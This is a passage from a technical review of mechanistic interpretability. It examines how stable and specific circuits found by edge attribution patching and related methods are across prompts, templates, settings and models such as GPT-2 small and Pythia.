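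Edge patching's score of 0.28 is hard to explain. Too few prompts would push the score towards 0.5, not below it. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, about the same as the gradient methods, so the exact scores apparently contained information about the planted circuit but ranked the edges in the wrong order. Random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5, which suggests that results from this one network are somewhat noisy.

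### How much the scores vary between prompts

An edge score is usually an average over many prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, to measure how much the scores vary between prompts. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was about 0.5 for exact scores and often above 1 for EAP.

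Scores can vary this much even when the wiring stays the same. If the toy network's corrupted input is always 0 and its clean inputs are 1, 1.5 and 2, the exact scores of A→C are 3, 6 and 9. Their coefficient of variation is 0.5, even though A feeds C in the same way every time. EAP's larger figure is more concerning because it includes errors in the estimates.

Averaging over prompts should remove much of this variation. The mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 5% if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and about 10% if it is 1. These errors hardly matter for the strongest edges, but they can easily reorder edges with scores close to the cut-off, and a circuit may contain many such edges.

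To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on changed data and compared the results with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in either one. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full model give different answers:

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
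| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same broad distribution | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Circuits from GPT-2 small were more stable than circuits from two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is odd because two new datasets should differ at least as much as two resampled datasets of the same size. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for choosing a verb form. The table is good evidence that circuits change with the data, but it doesn't reliably show which kind of data change affects them most.

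Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### How much the settings matter

The choice of settings can change a circuit even more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the EAP procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to predict the end year of a war. One version summed the scores and used mean values as replacements, while another took the median score and used values from the corrupted input. The circuits from these two versions had a Jaccard index of only 0.086.

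The difference in circuit size accounts for some of this. One circuit had 28 edges and the other 10, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller. The reported value corresponds to three shared edges. But the two circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20, so neither is preferable on faithfulness. A researcher who ran only one version would see no sign of the other circuit.

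The other two tasks are less informative about whether a working circuit would be stable, because their circuits don't work. On IOI, two versions shared a single edge, for an index of 0.071, but every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. For verb forms, every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 73%.

The graph also depends on how the input is corrupted. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. This is partly expected, because small and large corruptions remove different information and so test different things about the model.

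### Different circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues separate three kinds of variance that a single average can mix: between samples of prompts, between phrasings of a task, and between individual prompts when the circuit is tested. They treat the first mainly as a scoring problem, which their conductance method reduces in some cases.

They consider the second kind much more serious. They took 1,000 prompts from several sentence templates, scored each prompt separately, and built a circuit for each. When GPT-2 small had to choose a verb form, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the tasks on IOI and the end years of wars, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

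This seems to contradict the index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, probably because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a dataset before building each circuit. An average over several templates can stay similar after paraphrasing, even if no single prompt uses all the edges in the resulting circuit. If half the prompts use one set of edges and half use another, averaging produces a circuit that contains both.

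Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since a task can be phrased in endless ways. In one example, they took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, and the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.

In models trained to have few nonzero weights, the overlap between templates increased as the weights became sparser. Sparsity might force these models to reuse one circuit. But for one of the two coding tasks tested, the overlap between different tasks increased about as much, so the circuits may have converged only because the models had fewer parts.

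In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove the dependence on phrasing by averaging gradients over paraphrases and keeping the directions that recur across different instances of the task. The method requires no corrupted prompts. On twelve tasks in two small models, it did about as well as the EAP methods or better, and its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. But it ranks components rather than edges, and it assumes that paraphrases share a computation, which Wu and colleagues question.

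### When a bad score is not a bad circuit

The third kind of variance is less worrying. Wu and colleagues found that a circuit which is faithful on average can score terribly on individual prompts. They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − f|, so 0 is perfect. For one prompt about verb forms, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but reached about 80 when they added more.

Such values arise mainly because the formula divides by the full model's effect, which can be close to zero:

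| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The circuit is much closer to the model on prompt 1, but its score there is 40 times worse. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, where prompts with small effects had the worst unfaithfulness but generally the smallest gaps between circuit and model.

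They also explain why circuits of a fixed size cover a smaller share of the behaviour on these prompts. When the model's effect is larger, most of the increase comes from the edges that were already strongest. If the edge scores are 8, 1 and 1 on one prompt and 2, 1 and 1 on another, the top edge accounts for 80% of the total on the first and 50% on the second. Comparing single prompts by faithfulness can therefore mislead unless the researcher also reports the gap.

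### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits that look different can work the same way. They reused the copying task on which they had compared ACDC with EAP-IG, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They built three datasets for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, then ran ACDC 75 times, once for each dataset on each of five Pythia models.

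Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the disagreement appeared even when the researchers drew a new dataset from the same band.

They then tested whether the differences mattered. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits recovered none of the task on their own, and 1% to 2% of them recurred in all three runs for that band. When they added these edges to the core shared by every band, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

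This is good evidence that most of the band-specific edges were arbitrary choices among substitutes. The test could also detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In the six networks where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used separate components, their procedure found circuits that differed in structure and function.

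However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common tokens, but circuits found with common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the circuits for rarer tokens having more edges.

The results conflict less with those of Wu and colleagues than the conclusions do. Changing a template can change where the relevant words are and what lies between them, so the model may have to do something different. Changing token frequency does not change the task's structure. The patterns of overlap also differ. Arbitrary choices could easily produce an index of 0.366 instead of 0.385, but not substantial overlap within groups of templates and almost none between them.

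Wu and colleagues infer from low overlap that the model has redundant algorithms for one task, but Bayat Makou and colleagues show that this doesn't follow from different edges alone. Their remedy, which would also apply to templates, is to run the circuit from one group on prompts from the other and check whether it still works. The example in which patching promoted the wrong verb suggests that it sometimes wouldn't, but one example can't show how often.

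### Is a task's circuit specific to the task?

Even a stable circuit may reveal little about a task if the model needs the same components for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the top 10% of components or MLP neurons. A task's circuit consisted of those that were selected for at least half of its prompts.

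They measured consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and compared the drop in a task's accuracy from losing its own circuit with the average drop from losing another task's:

| Circuits made of | Scored by | Consistency (median) | Specificity (extra drop in accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
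| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating the circuit for addition harms performance on a science question about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but circuits for different prompts share few neurons. Sparse autoencoder features, tested on one model, behaved much like neurons.

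The result for whole components follows partly from the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks in the Gemma models, and any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, whatever the tasks. High consistency and low specificity were therefore nearly unavoidable for whole components, although this arithmetic doesn't apply to the neuron circuits.

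The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. These circuits are sets of nodes, and agreement on edges would probably be lower, since two graphs can contain the same nodes but connect them differently.

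### Are groups of neurons unique, and do their effects transfer?

Researchers often change a group of neurons and show that the model then gives a different answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) checked how much of such a group is necessary by choosing 12 neurons and testing all 4,096 subsets.

The main experiment used two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to the answer, Scar. Yavuz patched in the neurons' values from the simpler question about the main character. In three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. Patching all 12 neurons was seldom necessary, and in one model four were enough to change "Scar" to "Simba".

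In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. The group is therefore not unique, but the model doesn't necessarily contain two separate mechanisms. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 and the lead is 3.5, any four neurons will change the answer, even though all 12 contribute to one sum. The effects in this experiment were close to additive, which may explain many of the alternative subsets.

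It would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. If effects add, two separate subsets can each overcome the right answer's lead only if the group's total effect is at least twice that lead. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.

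The groups of neurons had similar effects on rephrased versions of the same question but much weaker effects on other questions, as expected if the neurons carry particular content. However, patching in values from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead considerably, so some of the effect must come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

Broad transfer can even be a sign that neurons don't respond to the specific input. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons by zeroing them while a model answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing the group reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on the original questions and by 24% on ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. Like C's bias in the toy network, these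 neurons affect the answer without carrying information about which question was asked.
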